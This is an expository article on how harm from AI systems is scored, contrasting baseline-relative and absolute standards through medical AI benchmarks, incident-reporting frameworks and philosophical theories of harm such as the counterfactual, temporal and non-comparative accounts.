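# Baseline-relative and absolute standards for scoring harm from AI systems

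## What a harm score measures

A harm score is a number or grade for how much harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, or could do, to people. Researchers assign these scores to chatbots that answer medical questions, companies consider them when deciding whether to release a new version, and regulators use them to classify systems. In all these uses, harm means a setback to someone's well-being or interests, such as an injury, a lost job, or unauthorized access to their medical records.

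A harm score can use either of two standards. Under a baseline-relative standard, harm is the shortfall between how well off people are and how well off they would be in some other state of affairs, called the baseline. The baseline might be a world without the system, a human doing the same job, or last year's version of the system. Under an absolute standard, a state counts as harmful or unacceptable because of how badly off people are in it, regardless of the alternatives. A system can pass by the first standard and fail by the second on the same facts, so anyone who can choose the standard after seeing the facts can largely choose the verdict.

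### The parts of the score

Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot what to do, and it tells him to rest. He has a heart attack overnight and survives with a weakened heart. The scorer starts from a failure, meaning a case where an AI system does something it should not or fails to do something it should. The scorer then has to identify the people affected (the man, and perhaps the daughter who now looks after him), describe the state they end up in, and place that state on a scale of well-being.

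In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, a philosophical paper on what makes a state harmful, Unruh (2022) suggests that severity depends at least on how much well-being a person loses and how long the loss lasts. A scale that left out duration would rate a week in bed and a lifetime in bed as equally bad. Unruh's simplest version multiplies the loss by its duration, so a fall in well-being from 100 to 50 that lasts ten years has a severity of 500. She calls this version overly simple, since other things may matter too.

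A man with a weakened heart is worse off than he would be with a healthy one and better off than if he had died, so a scorer needs a standard to compare his welfare with before deciding whether he was harmed. Unruh writes W for a person's level of welfare, C for a baseline and T for a fixed threshold. In the basic form of her account, someone suffers harm if W < C or if W < T. Other philosophers accept only one of these tests, and they also disagree about what C should be, but both tests require a standard in addition to an accurate measure of W.

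Two benchmarks for medical AI (standard sets of test tasks) fill in these parts quite differently. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), a language model answered 3,000 questions from medical examinations and biomedical research. Five language models, including the one that wrote the answers, then rated each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as false information, needless expense and loss of privacy. An answer counts as critical if its median rating for any one kind reaches 0.4, as 235 of the 2,849 non-blank answers did. This standard is absolute because the threshold stays at 0.4 regardless of how a doctor or a search engine would have scored on the same question.

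*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases modelled on real written requests from physicians for a specialist's advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 is a harm of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 to 9 is a harm of omission. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so this benchmark, unlike the first, doesn't count the price of a needless scan.

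An omission, such as leaving out a blood test, counts as a harm only by comparison with the care that the specialists thought right. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice were omissions, so a reader who distinguishes failing to help someone from harming them would have to exclude most of the severe errors from the count of harms.

### Failure, risk and harm

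No patient received any of the advice in either benchmark, so Wu and colleagues write of the *potential* for severe harm. Potential and actual harm are easy to confuse because people use "harm" to mean the state of a system, the risk that state creates, and what eventually happens to someone.

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give an example that distinguishes a system's disposition from the harm that results. A self-driving car cannot detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If it drives through the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, there is only what Hoffmann and Frase call a harm issue, a case in which harm could plausibly occur in the future. The car's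 disposition to miss red lights in low sun is the same in all three cases, and was the same while the car was in the garage, but a pedestrian is hurt only in the first case.

Risk depends on both the defect and who is exposed to it. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. Likewise, a chatbot that gets one drug dose in a hundred wrong creates almost no risk in a laboratory where nobody acts on its answers, but the same error rate creates a great deal of risk in a hospital where nurses do.

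A defective system with no victim scores as risk and not yet as harm, because harm is a setback to someone's well-being. People who learn that their car runs red lights may lose sleep or pay for taxis, and those are harms in their own right. But a danger that nobody notices and that comes to nothing leaves everyone's health, money and peace of mind unchanged. Scoring exposure as harm would also count any resulting injury twice, once at exposure and again when it happens. Still, a defect that may kill hundreds next month can be a better reason to withdraw a product than an injury that has already healed.

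Official terms don't always separate actual harm from potential harm. Perset and Aranda call an event an "AI incident" if it leads to actual harm and an "AI hazard" if it plausibly could, with near misses among the hazards, but an annex uses "harm" for both. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts every event that did or could have caused harm as an incident, and treats the degree to which the risk materialised as a separate dimension. This preserves the distinction as long as people who use the data keep that dimension. The OECD's reporting form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has a single severity field with the options hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A near miss that could have killed someone is recorded as a serious hazard,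 and a sprained wrist as an incident. Anyone who converts this field into a number has to decide how much weight to give a near miss relative to an actual injury.

### Suffering harm and doing harm

Even when there is a victim, Unruh separates two questions. If Ann throws a stone at Bob and breaks his nose, one question is whether Bob is in a harmed state, and the other is whether Ann harmed him, that is, whether she brought that state about. In another of Unruh's cases, Al breaks Tim's nose, but somebody else would have broken it if Al hadn't. Tim's nose is just as broken as it would be if Al had been the only threat, so on Unruh's view he still suffers harm. How much of that harm to attribute to Al is open to argument.

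With AI systems, the second question is often the harder one. Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as an AI harm only if it is directly linked to the system's behaviour, such that it would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. By this test, the crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi in 2017 was not an AI harm, because it happened when staff had not applied the train's brakes after a maintenance check. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018 was an AI harm, because the car's software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her late.

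Harm can be linked to an AI system that did not malfunction. A program that generates fake pornography of a real person may work exactly as its makers intended and still harm that person. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the program should have refused, which can't be determined by measuring the harm.

### Expected harm

A harm score given before a system's release has to be a forecast, because no harm has happened yet. The score is usually the expected harm, which is the probability of each possible outcome times its severity, added up over all the outcomes.

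Expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, s₁ is its severity, and so on. A product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an injury of severity 50 has an expected harm of 0.05 per user. So does a product with a one-in-twenty chance of causing a rash of severity 1. Many people would want to treat these two products differently, but expected harm doesn't distinguish between them.

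The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as a "combination" of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. This wording doesn't require multiplying the two, or even expressing risk as a number. KASTEL's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a German research project's summary, points out that the word "risk" implies quantification, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which bring in a qualitative perspective. The severity of an unlawful arrest, for example, has no obvious numerical value.

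Multiplying also doesn't settle which standard to use. A weakened heart gets one severity score if the scorer measures down from a healthy heart and another if they measure from a fixed level of acceptable health, so the total depends on which standard they chose.

### One assistant, four verdicts

In a hypothetical example, 30 of every 10,000 people who consult a health-advice assistant suffer a serious injury within the following year. The rate was 20 with the previous version of the assistant. It is 50 among people who call a telephone line with human advisers and 80 among people with no service. The health authority has declared a rate of 10 tolerable. The groups are alike in age and health, and the injuries are equally bad, so only the service differs.

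| Point of comparison | Serious injuries per 10,000 people | The assistant's 30, by comparison | Verdict on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 20 | 10 more | Harmful |
| Human phone line | 50 | 20 fewer | Beneficial |
| No service | 80 | 50 fewer | Beneficial |
| Tolerable level | 10 | 20 more | Harmful |

The first three rows are baselines. AI developers call the risk that a system adds to such a baseline its marginal risk. The 10 in the last row is a fixed level that no actual service needs to have achieved, and it would stay at 10 if the phone line closed.

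Calculating expected harm makes the verdicts more exact but doesn't show which one to use. If each injury has a severity of 50, the assistant's expected harm is 0.003 × 50 = 0.15 per user. That is 0.05 more than under the previous version and 0.25 less than with no service.

The totals also do not show whom the assistant has harmed. Of the 30 people injured, perhaps 25 would have been injured without any service too, while the other five took bad advice and would otherwise have stayed well. In that case the assistant spared 55 people and injured five. Those five have a complaint, but the net figure of 50 fewer injuries does not show it.

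Wu and colleagues found a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. They also scored an imaginary adviser that does nothing, and its rate was 37%. The worst model's rate is alarming on its own, but it is still lower than the rate for doing nothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that a harm score has to be compared with the alternative, and that the harm of leaving things as they are counts too. That is a good argument for patients who would otherwise get no advice, but a much weaker one for a patient who could see a specialist in the morning.

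Incident reports will not supply the missing comparison. None of the 29 items on the OECD's form covers what would have happened without the system. A database built from such forms could in principle include all 30 injuries, but not the 50 that the assistant averted, because nobody reports an injury that did not happen.

The table gives four verdicts, and it is unclear which one is the harm score. The company will probably advertise 50 fewer injuries, while a user who was content with the old version will point to 10 more, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. The nature of harm may make one row of the table the right one. If it doesn't, "the assistant is harmful" is incomplete until someone specifies a standard, and the dispute is over who gets to choose that standard.

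## Harm as being worse off than a comparison

On what is probably the most widely held theory of harm, the right comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. That is a question of fact, so nobody gets to choose which row of that table to use. The phone-line row applies to a user who would have called the phone line if the assistant had not existed, and the no-service row applies to one who would have sought no help. The tolerable level of 10 can't serve as the comparison, because it doesn't describe anything that would have happened to anyone.

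### The counterfactual account

Philosophers call this theory the counterfactual comparative account. Purshouse credits its most famous version to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* lists Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) among its defences, and Justin Klocksiem answered five objections to it in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). As Hanna states the account in *Harm* (2015), an event e harms a person S overall if and only if S fares better in the closest possible world without e than S actually fares as a result of e.

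A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest worlds are those most like the actual one. Hájek writes in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that philosophers agree to an unusual extent that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the closest worlds where A does.

The account also gives harm a size. With W for the person's actual welfare and C for their welfare in the closest world without the event,

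Harm of e = C − W

A negative result is a benefit. If welfare means the total over a lifetime, the account explains how death can be bad for someone who feels nothing afterwards. A woman who dies at 40 but would otherwise have had 40 more good years loses the value of those years. The word "overall" in the definition allows for mixed effects, since a rescuer who breaks your leg while saving your life harms you in one respect but benefits you overall.

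Under this account, the choice of a baseline becomes a question of fact only after the scorer has picked which event to evaluate. If the event is the release of the new version of the health assistant, the closest world without it probably contains the old version, and the new version did harm. If the event is the existence of the assistant in any version, the closest world without it may contain only the phone line, and the assistant did good.

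### Comparison with the past

On the temporal comparative account, people suffer harm when they become worse off than they were before. This baseline is easier to observe. It differs from the one in the table's "previous version" row, which compares one product's users with another's.

The two accounts disagree whenever things were already changing. In one invented case, a thief steals the drug that would have cured a woman's arthritis. In another, a doctor slows a man's incurable disease.

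| Case | Welfare before | Welfare now | Welfare otherwise | Temporal account | Counterfactual account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief steals a cure | 50 | 50 | 90 | No harm | Harm of 40 |
| Doctor slows a decline | 80 | 60 | 40 | Harm of 20 | Benefit of 20 |

Most people would side with the counterfactual account in both rows, and Unruh reports that philosophers seldom take the temporal account seriously because such counterexamples seem to refute it. She thinks they are less damaging than they seem. If suffering harm and doing harm are separate matters, the man in the second row suffers harm because his health is failing, but the doctor does not harm him. The stolen cure is harder to explain this way, because the woman is no worse off than she was last week. But Unruh does not rely on the temporal account alone. Her hybrid view also allows a painful condition to count as a harm without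 any comparison. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) also defends a historical baseline, as part of a theory on which harming is a kind of causing.

Scoring AI systems by before-and-after measurements alone has a serious flaw. It misses the harm done when a system denies people a treatment they were about to receive, because every measurement stays the same.

### A second cause in waiting

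The counterfactual account faces a problem when something else would have done the damage anyway. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, describes a case in which you punch someone and break his nose. If you hadn't, he would have been hit with a baseball bat and hurt more badly. He is better off than he would have been without the punch, so the account implies that you benefited him. Philosophers call this preemption, because the first cause takes effect before the second can.

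In overdetermination, both causes operate at once. Suppose two bullets strike a woman at the same moment, and either would have killed her instantly. Neither shot made her worse off than she would have been without it, so by this standard neither harmed her overall, though she would be alive if nobody had fired. Two rival companies could make the same excuse if each one's chatbot would have told the man with chest pain to rest, since he would have got the same advice from the other.

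Hanna accepts these verdicts about overall harm and argues that harm in one respect explains why they seem wrong. An event harms someone in one respect if it is bad in itself for them, brings about something bad, or prevents something good. If death is painless, neither bullet meets any of these conditions, because the woman would have lost the same years of life to the other bullet. Hanna therefore adds that an event also harms someone in one respect if it belongs to a group of events that together meet one of the conditions. The two bullets together deprived the woman of her future, so each counts as harming her in one respect. He borrows the idea from Neil Feit's 2015 theory of harm that several events do jointly.

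This view has some plausibility. Ben Bradley, the account's best-known critic, imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Bradley thinks the heart attack plainly harms Batman. Yet he grants that if Batman had known he was about to die either way, he would probably not have cared which killed him, and that this counts in favour of saying the heart attack did no overall harm. Hanna adds that Batman would care if one death hurt more. A joint verdict also seems right for the two chatbots, although it doesn't settle how much of the harm to attribute to each company.

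The reply works less well against a case that Alastair Norcross devised. Bobby Knight flies into a rage at a philosopher called Phil and chokes him, but without his anger-management classes he would have dismembered Phil. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the choking benefits Phil overall. Bradley objects that an attacker could then turn his assaults into benefits "merely by becoming a rage-filled lunatic" who would otherwise do something worse. Appealing to joint harm doesn't help here, and Hanna notes that Feit's theory also counts the choking as a benefit. If the law adopted the plain account, a firm could defend a dangerous product by proving that it had nearly released a worse one.

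### Comparing with an act left undone

Hanna's solution is to change the baseline for free acts to the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act *of that type*, where the agent's fundamental intentions determine the type. Knight intends both to hurt Phil and to restrain himself, but the intention to hurt Phil explains both what he did and what he would otherwise have done. So the right comparison is with a world where Knight doesn't try to hurt Phil at all, and Phil is better off there. If Knight had no real control, Hanna keeps the original verdict. For example, a man who is turning into the Hulk, and who can avoid smashing you only by locking you in a basement, benefits you by doing so.

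Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* gives a case that this repair does not handle. Suppose Knight also has the delusion that beating people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he had not meant to hurt Phil, he would have beaten him with the bat to help him, and Phil would have fared even worse. Knight's fundamental intention in that world is different, so by Hanna's test the choking was not a harm. Hanna suspects that intentions diverge in this way only when the agent lacks control, so he could answer that a man with such a delusion lacks it. That answer seems strained, because a person can act freely on a false belief about what is good for others.

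Hanna's rule also covers only free acts, and he keeps the plain account for mere events. A chatbot's answer is presumably a mere event, unless it counts as part of what the chatbot's builders freely did. If it is a mere event, the excuse about the rival chatbot is still available.

Immerman's own proposal leaves out intentions and holds that an agent harms someone exactly when that person would have fared better had the agent done nothing at all. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have gone about his day, so the choking harmed him regardless of what else Knight had in mind. The proposal also avoids the opposite mistake of counting a benefit as a harm. If someone cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal she would have enjoyed more, the plain account counts the kind words as a harm. Immerman's proposal counts them as a benefit because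 they leave her better off than doing nothing would have.

Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that people often do several things at once. Suppose a woman kicks you hard while singing a song you like. If she had done nothing at all, you would have missed the song but avoided the kick, and been better off, so the comparison counts her singing as harmful. One could remove only the singing and keep the kick, but then one has to say what she would have done instead of singing, which is the kind of question that caused the trouble with Knight.

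A reply from an advice system often contains both a dangerous suggestion and a sensible one. Comparing the whole reply with no reply shows whether the patient was better off for having asked, but not which suggestion did the damage. A developer needs to identify that suggestion to fix the system.

### Benefits withheld

If harm is measured literally against doing nothing, an agent who does nothing can never harm anyone, because the act and the baseline are the same. The do-nothing adviser that Wu and colleagues scored would count as harming nobody, although their scoring gave it a high rate of severe harm. The plain counterfactual account carries the opposite risk of counting too many failures to help as harm.

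In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have loved them, but the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible because merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them.

Hanna replies that the account doesn't turn every missed chance to help into a harm. It applies to events, and something that never happened isn't obviously an event. Even a decision not to help may be harmless. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. In the closest world without that decision, Batman may have forgotten the idea, in which case Robin still has no Batmobile. The golf clubs are different because Batman already intended to give them to Robin.

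In that case Hanna thinks Robin did suffer a small harm. He argues that the Joker surely harmed Robin by depriving him of the clubs, but the Joker's scheme affected Robin only through Batman's change of mind, so if the change of mind did no harm, neither did the Joker. Those who still think golf clubs are too trivial can add a minimum size to the definition, so that only a large enough shortfall counts. This would exclude the clubs, but the question of principle would remain because the example could involve a fortune instead.

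Klocksiem's 2012 defence takes a different approach, using an example in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Klocksiem thinks Archie's change of mind suggests he was never likely to give the hat away, so the world in which Jughead gets it is too remote to serve as the baseline. We tend to speak of harm when someone stops a better outcome that was already on its way, and of a failure to benefit when someone would have had to intervene to produce it. Hanna agrees with Klocksiem if Archie keeps the hat out of selfishness. But Archie might instead keep it because a snobbish fashion critic mocks it and he fears Jughead won't like it. In that case, nothing suggests that his intention to give it away was weak, and the closest world in which he doesn't change his mind may well be one in which Jughead gets the hat.

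Klocksiem's distinction is useful for omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. A chatbot that leaves out a blood test harms the patient if the doctor would otherwise have asked a specialist who would have ordered it. If the doctor would have asked nobody, the same omission fails to help the patient but doesn't make him worse off.

Some people prefer to use duty to decide whether an omission is harmful. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which computes harm with causal models, compares keeping the clubs with handing them over if the gift was ethically required, and with keeping them if it was not. This fits ordinary speech well, since we would say that a nurse who withholds a patient's medicine harms him, but not that a stranger who never brought any does. Hanna and Bradley both resist making the definition of harm depend on morality. Bradley points out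 that a boulder that falls on you by itself harms you just as much as one that someone pushes, though only the push involves wrongdoing. Hanna would say that the nurse is more to blame than the stranger, but that this is a difference in blame rather than harm.

### Two coins

The objections so far concern verdicts that seem odd. Carlson argues that the account also gives bad guidance about what to want. A machine picks one of two coins and tosses it, with these results:

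| Coin | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin 1 | Win $2,000 | Win $1,000 |
| Coin 2 | Lose $2,000 | Lose $1,000 |

Suppose coin 1 lands tails and you win $1,000, but heads would have won you $2,000. On the counterfactual account, tails harmed you, because you would have been better off if the coin had landed heads. Coin 2 also lands tails, and you lose $1,000 when heads would have lost you $2,000, so the same account implies that tails benefited you. Carlson takes it as a platitude that people have a reason to prefer an outcome that benefits them to an alternative that does not. The counterfactual account conflicts with this, because anyone would rather win $1,000 than lose it, even though the account classes the win as a harm and the loss as a benefit.

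Ranking AI systems by how far each falls short of its own baseline is a mistake, because the baselines differ. Suppose an assistant in a city with excellent clinics causes more injuries than the clinics would have. A much worse assistant, in a district with no doctors, prevents some injuries. The first is scored as harmful and the second as beneficial, even though patients do better with the first.

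A defender could reply that harm measures only how much difference an event made, and that people can decide which outcome to prefer by comparing their welfare in each. On this view, the harm of tails on coin 1 is real but gives no reason to prefer coin 2. Carlson would insist that people could then no longer decide what to avoid by asking what is harmful.

Carlson also considers using the best available alternative as the baseline for every option, so that an event harms you whenever something better could have happened. This solves the problem of the coins but creates others. On this view, you harm a stranger if you give her $1,000 when you could have given $2,000, and a lottery harms her if it awards her second prize. The corresponding rule for AI systems would class every product as harmful whenever a better one was possible.

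### "This rather than that"

It may be a mistake to expect a single baseline. On a contrastive version of the account, an event is harmful only relative to a stated alternative. In Carlson's example, being punched rather than not being hit harms you, but being punched rather than hit with a bat benefits you. Contrastivists think there is no further fact about whether the punch harmed you. This version also resolves the coin problem, since getting tails on coin 1 rather than tails on coin 2 is a benefit.

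Norcross holds a view of this sort. According to Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm*, Norcross's theory supports only statements that an act leaves a person worse off than one alternative and better off than another. Norcross is a contextualist, so he holds that when people say an act harmed someone, the alternative they are comparing it with depends on the conversation. People discussing Knight's assault on Phil usually compare it with Knight not touching him, so "Knight harmed Phil" is true when they say it. The same words might be false among Knight's anger-management counsellors, who compare the assault with Knight dismembering Phil.

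Klocksiem's 2012 defence also relies on context, but he keeps the plain account and makes the meaning of "would have" depend on context. In one of his examples, you come to kill a man but leave him alone because I have already broken his legs. If I acted out of malice and knew nothing of your plans, the relevant comparison may be with a world where everyone leaves him alone, and I harmed him. If I broke his legs to save his life, the comparison is with his death, and I benefited him. Carlson doubts that my motives should decide whether the man suffered harm, which ought to depend mainly on facts about him. He also objects that Klocksiem never makes clear what determines the context. If attention does, one can revive the coin example by attending only to the other side of whichever coin landed.

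Each of the table's four verdicts on the health assistant is relative to a particular comparison. A contrastivist would not think the table needs a fifth row for the true harm, and many statisticians would probably agree.

Bradley objects that this makes harm useless for ethics. Nearly everything anyone does leaves someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another, so nobody could obey a rule against harming people or break a rule in favour of benefiting them. Norcross accepts much of this, and denies that harm has a fundamental role in ethical theory. A contrastivist who wants to keep the rules could write the alternative into each one. "Do no harm" might mean "leave no patient worse off than a competent doctor would have". People can obey such a rule, but whoever writes it has to justify the chosen comparison on grounds other than the meaning of "harm".

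In 2024 Eggleston defended plain statements of the form "act A harms person X" against Norcross, criticising both Norcross's contextualism and his reasons for rejecting the standard account. Ordinary practice supports Eggleston to some extent, since a victim who tells the police that an attacker harmed him does not expect them to ask "rather than what?" But such statements work best when the alternative is obvious, and it usually isn't obvious for a product that replaces some services and competes with others.

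### Comparisons with no answer

Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, claims that the account fails in ordinary cases as well, not just in a few cases like double gunmen and thwarted gifts, where a defender can accept bad verdicts. In most standard cases, he argues, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would *not* have been better off. If the account requires the first claim to be true, most ordinary harms do not count as harm.

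On the usual theory of "would have", it can be untrue both that someone would have been better off without an act and that they would not have been. Suppose Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. If she had not thrown it just then, she might have walked on, or she might have thrown it a moment later and hit his eye. If one of these possibilities is closest to what happened, it settles whether Bob would have been better off. If several are equally close, "Bob would have been better off" is true only if he does better in all of them, and "Bob would not have been better off" is true only if he does better in none. If he is healthy in one and half-blind in another, neither claim is true.

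Carlson had noticed a small version of this. You throw a dart and hit a board worth $1,000, which has a thin ring around it worth $1,200. Had you missed the board, you might have hit the ring, or you might have won nothing. On the counterfactual account, he says, hitting the board then neither harms nor benefits you. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, had also raised a challenge from physics. If physical processes are a matter of chance, almost any event might have been followed by a freak event. If Ann had kept her stone, a gust of wind might have dropped a branch on Bob.

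We can avoid the problem from physics by leaving atypical scenarios out of the comparison, though this is only one option. Doing so excludes the branch, but it helps less with Ann, because throwing a stone one second later is not atypical.

A more promising answer is to replace certainty with probability. Hanna, who has some sympathy with the view that claims about what people would freely have done are neither true nor false, suggests in a footnote that his discussion could run on what they would *probably* have done. Suppose Bob's welfare is now 70. Without the throw, he has a nine-in-ten chance of 100 and a one-in-ten chance of 20. His expected welfare without the throw is then

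0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92

and the expected shortfall is 22. This gives Bob a complaint and a number. It is no longer the original account, though. There is no way the afternoon could have gone in which Bob ends up 22 points better off, and the figure averages over lives he might have had.

A defender can also reply that the problem, if real, affects much more than claims about harm. "She would have lived if she had worn a seat belt" faces the same problem, and courts and doctors rely on such claims every day. Hájek argues that appeals to the "most similar" worlds have general structural problems, which suggests that the fault may lie in the theory of "would have". This is a fair reply to anyone who uses counterfactuals elsewhere, but it has less force against someone whose theory of harm doesn't need them. That person can say that Bob's broken nose is bad for him regardless of what Ann might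 have done instead.

For AI systems, the objection is a bigger problem for claims about individuals than for claims about rates. Comparing the injury rate among the health assistant's users with the rate among similar people who had no service does not require any fact about what would have happened to a particular user, but claiming that five of the injured would otherwise have stayed well does. If Wingårdh is right, it may not be true of any of those users that they would have been better off without the assistant, even though bad advice led to their injuries.

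### Doing without the notion

Bradley drew a more drastic conclusion from preemption and omission. In "Doing Away With Harm" (2012), he called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended that moral theorists avoid appealing to it. He wanted a theory that matches our firm judgements about cases and explains why harm matters to the person who suffers it and to morality, but he found none that did both. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* is nearly as pessimistic. It considers the two leading families of theory, the counterfactual one and one on which harming people means causing them to be in a bad state, and judges that "probably neither" is true.

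Hanna thinks Bradley asks too much of a theory of harm. People who think about harm tend to have the worst kinds in mind, and principles such as John Stuart Mill's, that people should be free to act as long as they harm nobody else, encourage the idea that every harm is serious. If some harms are trivial, a theory can count the loss of a set of golf clubs as a harm without being mistaken. Immerman thinks the preemption problem can be solved and sees no need to give up the notion of harm.

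A scorer who followed Bradley's advice would lose less than it seems. A report on the health assistant could leave out the word "harm" and list the rate of serious injury with each service and with none, without losing any information. But a regulator enforcing a rule against harmful products can't delete the word, and a company that drops it still has to decide whether the assistant's injury rate is too high.

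## Harm as being in a bad state

On the non-comparative account, people suffer harm when they are in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or disability, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Gardner (2014), in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, gives the matching definition of doing harm, on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be in a bad state.

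In Unruh's notation, the test is whether W < T, which doesn't involve the baseline C. The test therefore handles preemption easily. Rabenberg (2015), in a different paper called *Harm*, imagines that Jim breaks a man's arm when Joe would otherwise have torn it off at the same moment. On the non-comparative account, the broken arm is enough to count as harm.

### Which states are bad

Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, holds that you harm someone if you cause them pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. She offers this as a sufficient condition, so there may be other harms. She also holds that there is always a strong moral reason against an act that harms.

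On this view, a surgeon who takes out a swollen appendix harms the patient, since he cuts her open and leaves her in pain. Most people would deny this. But as Harman argued in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), the clear judgment about this case is that the surgeon acts permissibly, and he can do so while harming the patient if he prevents something worse. She thinks the harm explains why surgery is a last resort.

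Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, objects that Harman's list is mostly about health. Many harms don't affect anyone's health, and she doubts that the list captures what is harmful about rape. She holds that a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes severely with their will. People feel pain whether or not they want to, and death removes any chance of acting on one's will. Whether a condition is a harm can therefore depend on the surroundings. Deafness is often a harm in a mostly hearing community, but Shiffrin thinks it may have been a much smaller harm, or none, on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where both hearing and deaf people used sign language.

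Shiffrin wants to explain why preventing harm seems to matter more than providing benefits of the same size or larger. This priority is hard to explain if harm and benefit are just movements down and up one scale, but it makes more sense if harm is a condition that cuts people off from their own lives.

Rabenberg tests such theories against a list of requirements drawn up by Bradley, who wanted to do away with the concept of harm. Rabenberg accepts five of them. A theory should fit the clear cases, apply to many sorts of beings, and identify what all harms have in common. It should not assume that harming is wrong or depend on a particular view of well-being. He is warier of the requirement that a theory explain why harm matters, because on a strict reading that requirement would exclude minor harms.

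Rabenberg thinks Shiffrin's view fails on clear cases. Mice probably have no wills, but people can certainly harm them. A man so depressed that he wants nothing still suffers harm if someone breaks his arm. Rabenberg adds that a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud thwarts the child's will without harming her. Shiffrin can answer the mud case, because she says that many preferences can go unfulfilled without making a person's life foreign to them. The depressed man is a harder case for her. She could call his broken arm a harm in some extended sense, as she does with damage to plants and insects, but a broken arm is one of the most central examples of harm.

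A broader version of the account leaves out the will. It lists the components of well-being, perhaps health, friendship and intelligence, and gives each an acceptability threshold, which may vary from person to person. Anyone below a threshold is in a bad state in that respect. This version covers the mouse and the depressed man. An AI scorer could adopt it fairly directly, with separate thresholds for health and privacy.

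### People who would not otherwise exist

The strongest argument for the non-comparative account comes from choices that affect who will exist. In Harman's example, a government considers a laxer policy on radioactive waste. The policy would spare the present generation some inconvenience, but leaking waste would later cause deformities in babies and early deaths from cancer in adults. The policy would also change which plants open and where people work, and therefore who meets whom and when they conceive. The people who fall ill would not have existed under the stricter policy.

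A comparative theorist seems committed to this argument:

1. An act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. The people who fall ill would otherwise not have existed, and their lives are worth living, so the policy does not make them worse off.
3. Therefore the policy does not harm them.

Yet the policy seems wrong because of what happens to those people. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit discussed at length in *Reasons and Persons*.

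Harman rejects the first premise. Cancer and early death are bad states, and the policy causes them, so it harms the people who suffer them. An opponent can reply that the policy also gives these people everything good in their lives, which outweighs the illness. Harman grants the benefits but denies that they count in favour of the policy, because under the stricter policy other people would exist and enjoy similar benefits without the cancer. The harm is then weighed only against some inconvenience.

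The same reasoning applies to a woman with a temporary condition who will have a blind child if she conceives now and a sighted one if she waits three months. It doesn't settle the case of a woman whose condition is permanent, because if she doesn't conceive, no other child will receive the benefits. Harman counts this in her theory's favour, since people disagree about the permanent condition but mostly agree about the temporary one.

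Harman's view implies that every parent harms their child, because every parent causes whatever is bad in their child's life. Harman accepts this and holds that the benefits of an ordinary life are large enough to justify harms of that kind, though some harms are too severe for any benefit to justify. That seems a reasonable view of procreation, but it uses the word "harm" much more broadly than people usually do.

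Comparative theorists can keep their first premise and explain the wrong differently. They can say that the lax policy is wrong because it makes the world worse, even though it is worse for nobody, which Harman calls the impersonal explanation. They can also appeal to a wrong that does not depend on harm. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, conclude that bringing a child into existence rarely meets the stringent conditions of Feinberg's theory of harm, and appeal instead to a principle of parental responsibility.

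Parental responsibility helps explain the case of the blind child but not the waste case, because the government is not the parent of the people affected. The impersonal explanation covers both cases, but it leaves out the complaint of the person with cancer, who would presumably say that the policy did something to *her*. A comparative theorist has to call that complaint mistaken, while Harman can accept it.

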